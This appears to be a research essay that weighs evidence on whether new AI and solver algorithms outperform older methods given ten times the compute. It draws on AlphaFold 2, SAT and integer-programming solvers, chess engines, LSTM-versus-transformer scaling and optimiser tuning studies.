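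He also compared EfficientZero's fourfold gain with the gains of earlier years. He guessed that MuZero was a twofold improvement over the best program of the year before, which was perhaps a fourfold improvement over its own predecessor. He would not find gains of four, two and four in successive years startling. If SPR was better than MuZero, some of EfficientZero's gain belongs to the previous year. For example, if SPR needed half as many frames as MuZero, the gains would be four, four and two, and EfficientZero's own contribution would be below the fourfold threshold.

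All of these figures count samples rather than compute. Christiano guessed that an academic asked in advance about combining SPR with tree search would have predicted a large gain in sample efficiency and a loss in compute efficiency. Searching ahead and learning repeatedly from saved frames both take many extra calculations per frame. EfficientZero could therefore need a quarter as many frames as its rival but more FLOP, and so lose a bet about compute. Nobody in the discussion estimated how much compute EfficientZero used.

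The rest of the argument was about how many people had been trying. Christiano said he might have given a new project like EfficientZero only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of making big progress if DeepMind had put at least as much effort into the problem after MuZero and failed. Without such an effort, he found the result much less surprising. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought Yudkowsky would count DeepMind's neglect against Christiano, since DeepMind regarded learning from fewer samples as important for reaching general AI. Christiano replied that he saw little interest in learning these particular games in two hours and that it was quite plausible DeepMind agreed. Ngo asked why DeepMind had then worked on Atari in two other projects. Christiano answered that those projects addressed different problems and that Atari was becoming a smaller part of DeepMind's work.

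Yudkowsky felt that Christiano's view had to "defy or excuse" a jump of this size. Christiano rejected that choice because he thought such jumps become steadily less likely as more people work on a task, but never impossible. He didn't think anyone could win much by citing isolated events to which he would give a 10 per cent chance. His point about probability is fair, but it makes EfficientZero nearly useless for settling the dispute after the fact, because nobody had recorded how crowded the field was or what odds each man would have given.

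The exchange did identify an assumption they disagree on. Yudkowsky said the work leading to world-changing AI might also be something few people had pursued since a prototype two years earlier. Christiano agreed that his view depended on this being false. He expected anything close to transformative AI to attract far more work than even language models did in 2021, and he considered EfficientZero's field at least a thousand times as neglected as that. He would be very surprised if a clever Atari paper turned out to be crucial to making robots work, because much larger teams with over $100 million in funding were working on that.

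### Protein folding

For AlphaFold 2, the published descriptions help explain why older methods might not have caught up even with ten times the compute, but they don't show how much compute would have been enough. AlQuraishi reviewed the papers for publication and discussed the design in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*. The method impressed him more than its results had, and he credited it with numerous conceptual innovations that "have nothing to do with compute power or 'engineering'". He thought it contained the equivalent of six or seven solid machine-learning papers.

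One of those innovations changed how the program predicts the three-dimensional shape into which a protein's chain of amino acids folds. Most earlier methods, including the first AlphaFold, predicted a two-dimensional table of the distances between the amino acids, and a separate step then found a structure to fit the table. AlQuraishi considered that step unsatisfactory. AlphaFold 2 also keeps a table of amino acid pairs, but throughout the process it passes information back and forth between the table and a one-dimensional description of the chain, and it obtains the final structure from that description. Its developers trained all the steps together to produce accurate structures.

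If someone had trained the first AlphaFold's network with ten times the compute, it might have predicted the distances better, but the separate step would still have limited how much the final structure improved. This is a plausible reason to expect the older method to level off. AlQuraishi had run into a similar limit with his own earlier program, which used LSTMs and had trouble with amino acids that are far apart in the chain but close together in the folded protein. None of this is a measurement, and good engineers with a larger budget might also have improved the separate step.

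Soon after the 2020 competition, AlQuraishi told a friend that academics would have needed about ten years to match DeepMind's result, while the friend thought two. After reading DeepMind's paper, he settled on at least five or six. He warned against judging the speed of academic work by RoseTTAFold, the academic program that followed AlphaFold 2. He thought the right comparison was between the best 2018 version of Rosetta, an earlier program, and its 2020 successor, trRosetta. Even that improvement, he added, owed a lot to the first AlphaFold.

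Christiano's rough guess was that a year of software progress is worth one doubling of compute. At that rate, five or six years are worth a factor of 32 to 64, which would easily beat older methods with ten times the compute. The friend's two years are worth a factor of only four, and AlQuraishi's original ten years about a thousand. This conversion is very weak, because Christiano's guess was about machine learning in general and AlQuraishi was estimating how long a small academic field would take to have the ideas. Still, it suggests that the informed opinion available in 2021 favoured AlphaFold 2 in the tenfold bet, unless the friend was right.

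A win for AlphaFold 2 would still be compatible with Christiano's doubts about any single clever innovation. If its compute-equivalent gain were 100 and came from seven equal ideas whose gains multiply, each idea would be worth a factor of only 1.9. For each to reach Christiano's threshold of four, the total would have to be over 16,000. AlQuraishi also mentions that a team at Facebook published one of the ideas separately, apparently after developing it at about the same time. This supports Christiano's expectation that different people will find the pieces, although DeepMind put them all together.

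Dividing the credit for AlphaFold 2's accuracy among its components would be hard. One component works directly with positions in three dimensions. When the developers removed it, accuracy hardly changed, as long as the program could still use recycling, which feeds its output back through the whole network up to three more times. The three-dimensional component might have mattered much more without recycling. Recycling also uses more inference compute, which a fair bet would have to allow the older methods too.

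Some of AlphaFold 2's ideas made it feasible to train. Its developers mostly trained it on fragments of up to 256 amino acids, but it can predict the structures of proteins with well over 2,000. AlQuraishi says that the compute required rises with the cube of the length. A protein of 2,048 amino acids would therefore take about 512 times as much compute as a fragment of 256, and he thought it nearly impossible to train such a large program on full-length proteins with the processors of the time. The compute used to train AlphaFold 2 therefore already reflects a large reduction from using fragments. The first AlphaFold also used fragments, though somewhat differently, so only part of this reduction would count as new.

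Researchers could also retrain AlphaFold 2 on a small fraction of the known protein structures and compare it with the first AlphaFold. OpenFold, an open-source version that outside researchers trained from scratch, makes this feasible. If the retrained program still won, the growth of the Protein Data Bank between the two systems could not explain AlphaFold 2's success. But the result would measure data efficiency rather than the effect of compute, because a network can go through a small set of structures many times and use as much compute as it would on the full set. The experiment also would not show what the first AlphaFold could do with more compute.

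To settle the bet, someone would have to train the first AlphaFold or trRosetta with ten times its original compute on the data AlphaFold 2 had, then compare its predictions with AlphaFold 2's on the same proteins. AlQuraishi's estimate is not based on such a test. Engineers could adjust the older program for its new size, but they could not let it predict structures directly or pass information back and forth as AlphaFold 2 does, because they would then be testing AlphaFold 2's ideas.

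## Old programs run on new computers: chess, SAT solving and optimisation

Anyone with a surviving copy of a 1990s chess engine can run it on a modern processor, without retraining it, and see how well it plays. The same is true of SAT solvers, which solve logical formulas, and of the optimisation programs that companies use in planning. These programs search for an answer afresh each time they run, so an experimenter can measure how the older method performs with more compute instead of guessing.

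Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers*, offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment of this kind. The experimenter first cuts the new engine's compute until it only just beats the old engine running on its original hardware, which gives the compute saving at the old budget. The experimenter then gives the old engine more compute until it matches the new engine on modern hardware, which gives the compute-equivalent gain at the new budget. Christiano wanted both numbers because newer software may be better on any computer or may only be better adapted to big ones. In his example, the new engine needs 1 per cent of the old hardware to beat the old engine, and the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware to match the new one. A factor of 100 would then be improvement that the old machine could already have used, and the remaining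 factor of 100 would be adaptation to bigger computers.

### SAT solvers on a Pentium III

A SAT solver determines whether a logical formula can be true. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "a or not b", whose variables are each true or false. The solver must find values that satisfy every clause or prove that there are none. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, too many to try. Until the late 1990s, the leading solvers used a method called DPLL, which guesses a value, works out what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Solvers with conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) then replaced them. When a CDCL solver reaches a contradiction, it works out which guesses caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination for the rest of the search.

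In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran new solvers on a 1999 computer (467 MHz Pentium III) and old solvers on a 2019 server (3 GHz). They allowed 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

| Solver | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
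| At least one old solver | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| At least one new solver | 124 | 198 |

The best new solver on the old computer solved 106 problems, and the best old solver on the new computer solved 93. But each side solved 124 if we count every problem that at least one of its three solvers could solve. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

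The table also shows why it is hard to divide the credit between the computer and the solvers. Starting from 87 problems, the new computer alone adds 37 and the new solvers alone add 37, but together they add 111, so a third of the improvement appears only when both are present. The number of problems solved is a crude measure, but the result is as we would expect if the new solvers make better use of a lot of compute.

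The choice of baseline matters here too. On a computer twenty years newer, Grasp solved only three more problems, while siege solved two and a half times as many as before. Testing Grasp alone would suggest that extra compute barely helps old solvers.

Fichte and colleagues also came close to testing a single idea, clause learning. They used solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who has written several generations of them in a uniform style, without hardware tricks. His CDCL solver, which uses clause learning, solved 31 problems on the 1999 computer, with or without a preprocessor that simplifies the formula first. His DPLL solver, which doesn't use clause learning, solved 4 on the 2019 computer without the preprocessor and 45 with it. So twenty years of hardware progress helped more than clause learning only when the older method could use the preprocessor.

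New solvers can be far faster than old ones on individual problems. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reproduces a table in which a 1994 solver takes 311 seconds on one problem and Grasp, a newer one, takes 0.02 seconds. The two may not have run on the same hardware, and João Marques-Silva, who collected such records, chose some of them to show how fast solvers had improved. Progress in the regular SAT competitions was much slower. Between 2007 and 2011, the best time fell by about 9 per cent a year on problems that had first taken less than a second, and by 24 per cent a year on those that had taken more than 100 seconds.

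### Linear and integer programming

Solving a linear program means finding the quantities that minimise a cost or maximise a profit, subject to limits on sums of multiples of those quantities. In a mixed-integer program, some quantities must also be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline schedules. This makes the problem much harder. Solvers split it into cases, called nodes, and rule out as many as they can.

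Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured the speed-ups from hardware and algorithms separately. For hardware, they ran the same old code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern desktop processor, which was about 20 times as fast. For algorithms, they ran old and new commercial solvers on the modern processor and compared the fastest old and new times on each problem. On average, the new solvers were about 9 times as fast on linear programs and 50 times as fast on mixed-integer programs. Multiplying these by the hardware speed-up gives total speed-ups of about 180 and 1,000 times.

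By this measure, solvers from around 2001 with ten times the compute would slightly outperform those of 2020 on the average linear program. Koch and colleagues say theoretical progress on linear programming was quite limited over that period. On mixed-integer programs, the 2020 solvers would win easily even against that extra compute.

The hardware test also helps to interpret the tie in SAT solving. In that test, the modern processor was nearly four times as fast as its higher clock speed alone would explain. If the same was true of the two computers that Fichte and colleagues used, the newer one was very roughly 24 times as fast as the older one. The old solvers would then have needed about 24 times the compute to match the new ones, and would probably have lost with ten times.

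The 50-fold figure covers only problems that both generations could solve. Of 240 problems in a standard collection from 2017, 149 could not be solved by any old solver within 24 hours on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average (a geometric mean) to solve these. Koch and colleagues did not calculate a speed-up for them, because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed. They also report that only 14 problems took the old solvers between 2 and 24 hours, so twelve times the running time let the old methods solve only 14 more problems. This is close to a direct test of the tenfold bet, and it supports Yudkowsky's expectation that old techniques often stop benefiting from more compute, at least for mixed-integer programs. Old solvers could solve nearly all the linear programs if given enough time and memory.

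The measured speed-up depends heavily on how one counts the failures. If every unsolved problem counts as having taken the full time limit, the speed-up on the 2017 collection is 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. This probably explains some of the disagreement in the literature. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate that solvers for mixed-integer programs became 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015 without any help from hardware. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Lodi that compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of one solver, CPLEX, and found a factor of 68. The 1991 version solved only 15 per cent of the problems within the time limit of 30,000 seconds, so counting failures at the limit would greatly understate its true running time.

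The chief executive of Gurobi, a rival to CPLEX, designed the benchmark and did the analysis for a 21-year record of progress in both solvers. Hernandez and Brown are also concerned that he had an incentive to show large gains, but they think the time limit made the estimate conservative.

A factor of 50 over twenty years averages only 22 per cent a year. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes the progress to decades of incremental improvements rather than any single technique. Christiano expects this kind of progress in commercially important fields. However, Hernandez and Brown note that the record is smooth partly because it averages over many problems of varying difficulty. Koch and colleagues say that when a previously unsolvable problem is first solved, the reason is almost always a better algorithm. In one of their examples,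 the number of nodes fell from 28,354 to one, and the time from 32 hours on the Pentium III to under three seconds on the modern processor. Hardware accounts for a factor of about 20 in that speedup, and the new solver for a factor of about 2,000.

### Chess engines at old and new speeds

Hippke had done the first half of Christiano's experiment before the prize appeared. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimated that a modern engine on a home computer from 1994 would play as well as Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) repeated the test more carefully with Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016. Hippke made the engine play against itself with half the thinking time, then halved the time again, and matched the resulting speeds to published benchmarks for old processors.

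Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level on 1997 hardware, whereas the engines of the time did not reach it on ordinary PCs until about 2006. Hippke therefore put Stockfish's lead at no more than ten years. His dates are approximate because his matching of speeds to years could be off by a factor of a few. He also thought that adapting Stockfish to the old processors might gain another factor of a few.

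Compute mattered much less at the high end of this range. Halving it lowered Stockfish's rating by 335 Elo points at 8,500 positions a move, but by only 14 at 17.5 million. The commonly quoted figure of about 70 points per doubling holds only in the middle of the range. Using it to convert a modern engine's lead into an equivalent amount of compute gives an answer that is much too small.

Later that month, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke tried the other half of the experiment. He ran Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, on a modern computer against Stockfish. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games, which showed that it was worse but not by how much. He then compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021, and found that the older one needed about 32 times the compute to match the newer one. A good home processor had become about eight times as fast over those years, which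 was enough to close between 30 and 50 per cent of the gap in Elo.

The newer Stockfish would therefore win a tenfold bet. But a factor of 32 is only five doublings in eight years, which is slower than Christiano's rough guess of one doubling a year for software progress. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less and assumed longer games would give a similar result. The factor also combines eight years of changes to the engine, so it doesn't show that any single change was worth a factor of four.

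### Neural evaluation and the chess record

In September 2021, Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether neural evaluation would show up as a jump in a graph of chess strength over time. A traditional engine judges positions with a formula that people wrote and tuned, while neural evaluation uses a trained network. Yudkowsky expected the slope to rise a little around Deep Blue, level off, and then jump with DeepMind's Alpha programs, though he said he had no strong opinion.

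Chess engines improved mostly steadily before neural evaluation. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes fairly regular progress since 1951. Grace found that engines had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades and that hardware accounted for roughly half of the gain, but her estimates of the hardware share were very noisy.

The main exception came in 2008, when a new version of the engine Rybka took the lead. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, which publishes the longest-running rating list, moved to faster computers at about the same time, raising the average program's rating by 120 points. Hippke dismissed the jump as an artefact of that list. Grace's evidence is stronger, because she found a large jump at around the same time on two other lists that had not changed their hardware. So one of the clearest jumps in the record happened twelve years before Stockfish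 12 introduced neural evaluation.

There is little evidence about neural evaluation itself. Hippke compared Stockfish versions from 2013 and 2021 on a list that tests engines at equal speed, and found a gain of 379 points, or about 47 a year. That is close to Grace's long-run rate, but half of her rate came from hardware, so the software seems to have improved about twice as fast as before. Two endpoints can't show whether most of the gain came at once in 2020. Even if all of it did, the jump would equal less than eight years of the long-run trend, and other changes presumably contributed. Christiano thought the Swedish list included only the first version of neural evaluation, and he wanted to see another data point after developers had refined it.

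The size of any jump would also depend on the computer. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that neural chess programs lose more strength on slow hardware than traditional ones do. A jump seen on 2020 computers might therefore be smaller or absent on computers from 1997.

### Code and test problems from different periods

A test that runs the old program unchanged is easy to define, but it doesn't give the old method the full benefit of the new computer. Koch and colleagues explain that 32-bit code cannot use more than four gigabytes of memory and that programmers have to redesign an algorithm substantially before it can use several processor cores. Their old solvers ran mostly on one core, while the new ones could use eight. Part of the 50-fold gain therefore comes from doing more calculations at once, which is extra compute when measured in operations. Graphics processors may widen this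 gap. No leading solver used them in 2020, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports that they now contribute to progress on linear programs.

New code can be just as badly suited to an old computer. MapleSat19 won the main SAT contest of 2019 and solved the most problems on the modern machine, but on the Pentium III it solved 29 fewer than Glucose. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation but suspected that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware. They were also wary of inviting others to repeat the contest, because developers might then optimise new solvers for old computers while nobody did the same for the old solvers.

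Test problems tend to favour the newer programs. Developers have tuned their solvers on the collections Koch and colleagues used. The SAT problems came from competitions held in 2009 and 2012, years after the old solvers appeared. Fichte and colleagues could not simply use older problems, because modern solvers finish most of them almost instantly. Tuning may matter less in SAT competitions than one might expect. Grace found that solvers improved faster on random problems, which the organisers replace every time, than on problems developers could have already seen.

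A commenter on Christiano's proposal argued that choosing chess selects against breakthroughs, because people can measure chess progress over decades only because it has been slow and consistent. Christiano agreed that fields differ and said he would happily study some that had had breakthroughs. But he described machine learning, too, as "a slow accumulation of little tricks", and thought evidence from several fields was better than none.

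A more serious limit is that most of these programs search but do not learn. The experiments count the compute a program uses while it runs, whereas the bets are mostly about training compute. For example, another commenter said that KataGo, a neural Go program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while considering only one continuation per move, and that older programs couldn't match this even on large clusters. Measured by running compute alone, that is an enormous gain for the new method, but training the network took far more compute than Go programmers had in the 1990s. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that had taken that much compute to produce, or at least to measure how much it contributed. Most of what a language model can do is knowledge of this kind, and giving the older method ten times the compute means training it again.

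## Retraining old and new methods side by side

Several groups have retrained older language models alongside newer ones on the same data, though with far smaller budgets than those for commercial models. The LSTM and the transformer are a natural first comparison because Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed them repeatedly in 2021.

### LSTMs in the 2020 scaling study

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) mainly studied transformers but also compared them with LSTMs trained on the same text, about 23 billion tokens (words or word fragments) from web pages linked on Reddit. The models processed the text in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers with the same number of parameters, but they did worse on later tokens, where they had to rely on their memory of the earlier text.

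Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs and transformers by number of parameters, not by compute. That may not matter much for ordinary versions of the two, because each uses every parameter about once per token, so models of equal size take about the same compute to train on equal amounts of text. It matters more for another design they tested, a transformer that applies the same parameters repeatedly, which did slightly better than a standard transformer of its size but used more compute per parameter. They also trained the models in their size comparisons until they had almost stopped improving. Elsewhere in the study, they found that this wastes compute and that it is better to train a larger model and stop early. For both reasons, their curves don't directly give a compute-equivalent gain.

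Gwern Branwen took the graph to show LSTMs floundering beyond 100 million parameters. Kaplan and colleagues made a more limited claim in their text, and a model can fall behind on later tokens while still improving with size. The speech study Branwen also cited doesn't show LSTMs levelling off either. It found that loss fell with an exponent of 0.197 for transformers and 0.167 for LSTMs. Branwen got his sixfold estimate by extending these curves over a 36,400-fold increase in compute, roughly the step from the speech models to GPT-3, and assuming that they started level. But he also described transformers as already twice as efficient in the range tested. If he meant that they needed half the compute, their advantage at GPT-3's level of compute would be about thirteenfold. Both figures assume that LSTMs keep improving along their curve beyond 100 million parameters.

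### LSTMs and transformers at matched compute

Gundlach and colleagues measured compute directly. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on samples of C4, a large collection of web text. They trained both kinds of model with the same tokenizer, on passages of 128 tokens, with 40 tokens of training text per parameter. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 processors.

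Gundlach and colleagues gave each architecture its own learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. At each of eleven model widths, they tried eight learning rates in short runs, fitted a parabola to the losses, and took its lowest point as the best rate. They then fitted a curve to these best rates to get the best learning rate for any size of model.

They then took the lowest loss that any model had reached at each level of compute from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards and fitted the curve

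L = 1.9 + A · C^(−b)

| Model | A | Exponent b |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Transformer with 2017-style components | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the factor is about 77 at 2017 compute levels. The exponents imply that each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies this factor by about 2.4.

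The LSTM would therefore win a tenfold bet at the higher loss, and the transformer would win it at the lower one. According to the fitted curves, the gain passes ten when the transformer uses about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which one A100 could perform in ten seconds at full speed. It passes Christiano's threshold of four with even less compute. If the curves hold, the transformer wins both bets at any amount of compute a language-model company would consider using.

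The larger factors depend on extending the LSTM's curve beyond the data. At 40 tokens per parameter, the largest LSTM would have used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the fitted curve doesn't reach a loss of 4.4 until close to 10¹⁸ FLOP. So the factor of 29 seems to be partly a projection. The factor of 77 certainly is, since the big transformer of 2017 used about a hundred times as much compute as the largest model in these experiments.

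The LSTMs also had most of their parameters in the vocabulary table. The largest was 384 units wide, so it stored 384 numbers for each of the tokenizer's 50,257 tokens. That table took up 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters, leaving only 1.2 million for the recurrent layer, while the largest transformer had about 16 million parameters outside its table. Making the LSTM bigger therefore mostly meant enlarging the table. Gundlach and colleagues tried adding a second recurrent layer, but it made the results worse at every size. Still, runs this small can't show whether the exponent of 0.067 would hold for an LSTM with most of its parameters in the recurrent layer.

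The test could understate the transformer's advantage, because Kaplan and colleagues found that advantage on later tokens, and a 128-token passage has few of them. It could also understate what the LSTM can do, because training traced each of the LSTM's errors back through at most 32 steps, giving it little chance to learn to use anything earlier.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimated that the transformer was equivalent to 20 to 50 times the compute, and Gundlach and colleagues cite this as a comparable figure for budgets around 10¹⁹ FLOP. It is weak corroboration, because Sanderson and colleagues divided the compute figures for convolutional ensembles in the original translation paper by those for the transformers, without retraining an older model. (They say the lower ratio comes from French, but the figure they use is for the German ensemble.)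 The doubts about ensembles as a baseline apply here too, and none of these ratios involves an LSTM.

### Changes that matter about equally at every scale

Gundlach and colleagues also replaced newer components with older ones, one at a time, in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They measured how much less compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3 with the newer components.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute saving |
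|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD | 1.67 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 |

An activation function transforms the numbers passing through the network, and a position encoding marks each token's place in the text. The optimiser is the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its parameters.

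None of these changes reaches a factor of two. To see whether they matter more at larger scales, Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together, kept the optimiser the same, and retrained the transformer at every size. The scaling exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. In separate runs, replacing AdamW with SGD barely changed the exponent but made training less stable. The researchers therefore call these changes scale-invariant.

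That is a reasonable approximation over the range tested. If the two transformer curves continued unchanged, a millionfold increase in compute would multiply the newer transformer's gain over the older one by 1.9 and its gain over the LSTM by more than 200.

Sanderson and colleagues had already proposed a similar distinction between compute-independent and compute-dependent advances. They tested it on two small GPT models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training each for 50,000 steps. They expected layer normalisation and rotary encoding to help at any scale. In the smaller model, layer normalisation cut the compute needed to match the unmodified version by a factor of 1.84, and rotary encoding cut it by 1.87. In the larger model, the factors were 1.42 and 1.35. With both changes and FlashAttention combined, the factor was 3.48 in the smaller model and 1.80 in the larger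 one.

Sanderson and colleagues took this as confirmation, because the changes helped at both sizes. But the combined saving almost halved when the model roughly doubled in size, so the saving is hard to call independent of compute. Two sizes are too few to tell whether it would level off or disappear at larger sizes.

They also tested two more efficient forms of attention, which they expected to do better at scale. Sparse attention had a factor of 0.52 in the smaller model and 0.96 in the larger one, and multi-query attention went from 0.67 to 0.93. These results fit their expectation, but the figures for the larger model don't fit their definition of the factor. With sparse attention, the larger model reached a loss of 3.418, against 3.542 for the unmodified model. A model that beats the unmodified model's final loss within the same number of steps should have a factor of at least one.

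### How much past progress the large changes explain

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much each innovation has contributed to language models by extending their curves to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute used in notable models of 2023. At that scale, they estimated a 3,360-fold total efficiency gain over the LSTM. Replacing the LSTM with a 2017-style transformer contributes a factor of 352, dividing compute better between model size and data contributes 3.7, and everything else they included contributes about 2.6.

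These factors multiply, so each change's share of the credit is proportional to the logarithm of its factor. The change of architecture gets 72 per cent, and the first two changes together get 88 per cent. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's earlier summary of the work, extrapolated to 2025 and gave the scale-invariant changes less than 10 per cent.

The second change corrects Kaplan and colleagues' mistaken advice to spend most of any additional compute on a larger model and rather little on more text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Later researchers traced the error to the small size of Kaplan's models, the omission of vocabulary parameters, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

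In Gundlach and colleagues' formulas, Kaplan's rule for 10²³ FLOP gives a model with about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens, while the corrected rule gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. The correction involves no new architecture, but its benefit depends strongly on scale. The two rules are almost equally good near 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the corrected rule improves compute efficiency by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ and about 7 at 10²³.

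Whether this counts as a new method depends on what engineers may change in the old one. If they may choose the best division of compute for the older model, as Davidson and colleagues require, that model gets the correction too and the gain disappears. The historical estimate is also uncertain because it assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule until the better one appeared. Gundlach and colleagues admit that for many models nobody knows which rule the developers followed.

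The same innovations yield much smaller gains when compute is limited. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at only a factor of about 20, less than the factor of 32 they expect from ten years of Moore's law. The total stays below 100 even if they combine the 7.9 they measured with other studies' estimates for mixture-of-experts, better datasets and better tokenizers. Ho and colleagues' statistical estimate from published models is 22,000, and most of the difference would come from applying the same few ideas with much more compute.

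These estimates partly support both sides of the 2021 dispute. Yudkowsky expected an occasional idea as important as the transformer to raise the whole trend, and on these estimates one change in architecture accounts for most of the progress. But much of its benefit arrived gradually, as budgets grew, so the loss of leading models could still have improved smoothly from year to year, as Christiano expected.

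Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on C4, which isolates the effect of architecture but leaves out better data, an important source of progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares both model recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 (a 2024 open model), and datasets, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens, taken from pages linked on Reddit. UltraFineWeb draws on scrapes of the whole internet and uses a trained classifier to predict which text will improve a model. In this comparison, data contributed more than model recipes, though the article calls it naive to conclude that model design mattered much less.

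Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that most measured software progress might come from better data, and much of the rest from a few scale-dependent changes. If so, an older architecture trained on today's text would have much of the advantage that people attribute to newer algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues are more cautious about data. They cite a large comparison in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, although its creators claimed a factor of ten for their own dataset.

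### What tuning does to the older method

Gundlach and colleagues based their LSTM on a recipe that Melis, Dyer and Blunsom published in 2017. Melis and colleagues tuned several recurrent networks by automatic search and found that a well-tuned standard LSTM outperformed newer designs that had supposedly surpassed it. Much of the apparent progress had come from tuning the new models more carefully than the old ones.

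The 2017 recipe also needed retuning. It included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it memorising a small dataset. Modern web datasets are so large that memorisation is hardly a problem. When Gundlach and colleagues trained an LSTM 64 units wide, its loss was 6.5 with the recommended dropout and 5.9 without it.

On the fitted curve for LSTMs, lowering the loss from 6.5 to 5.9 takes about eight times as much compute. The conversion is rough because the curve describes the best model at each budget, and the result here comes from a single small network. Even so, one setting made about as much difference as switching from an LSTM to a modern transformer did at a loss of 5.3. Using the published recipe unchanged would have greatly overstated the transformer's advantage.

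In image recognition, an older architecture may have fully caught up with a newer one after being tuned and given a lot of compute. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that convolutional networks trained on a very large image collection matched vision transformers at comparable compute. Many researchers had expected convolutional networks to fall behind at that scale. The comparison was not fully matched, because the vision transformers' scores came from earlier publications.

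The most thorough evidence about tuning concerns optimisers. AdamW has long been the standard for language models. It keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and a running average v of the gradient's square. It then moves the parameter by an amount proportional to m/√v. Newer optimisers such as Muon, Soap and Shampoo treat a whole matrix of parameters together. Muon, for example, replaces a gradient matrix G = UΣVᵀ with approximately UVᵀ. Σ holds the strength of the gradient in each direction, so removing it makes the steps equal in size in every direction.

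Inventors of new optimisers have often claimed that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested these claims on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For models of up to about half a billion parameters, they tuned AdamW and the other optimisers with the same procedure. They varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped. They trained the models on one to eight times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends.

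The common AdamW baseline was badly tuned, with settings that several earlier studies had copied from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate, a speed-up as large as most of those claimed for new optimisers. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, the best new optimiser was at most 1.4 times as fast.

Each method also needs its own settings. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, works best at about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for a similar optimiser called Lion. Details outside the optimiser can also matter. The developers of Sophia, another new optimiser, tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their software didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best rate much lower than usual. Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up from Sophia on models below half a billion parameters.

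Each speed-up is an estimate of how much more text AdamW would need to reach the same loss with a model of the same size. This comparison probably favours the new optimisers slightly, because someone with that much extra compute could also have enlarged the AdamW model. The speed-ups still shrank as models grew. For Muon and Soap, they were about 1.3 to 1.4 times on the smallest models and about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At the largest size, AdamW and Muon had nearly the same average score on a set of standard language tests (67.15 and 66.98 per cent).

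Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute that the new optimisers' advantage shrinks as models grow. They suspect that the settings earlier testers used for the new optimisers became less suitable at larger sizes. An exhaustive search at every size would take too much compute, so testers tune a small model and use a rule to adjust its settings for larger ones. Qiu and colleagues derived a rule for each optimiser by requiring that one training step change every layer's output by a similar amount at any width. They also set weight decay in inverse proportion to width.

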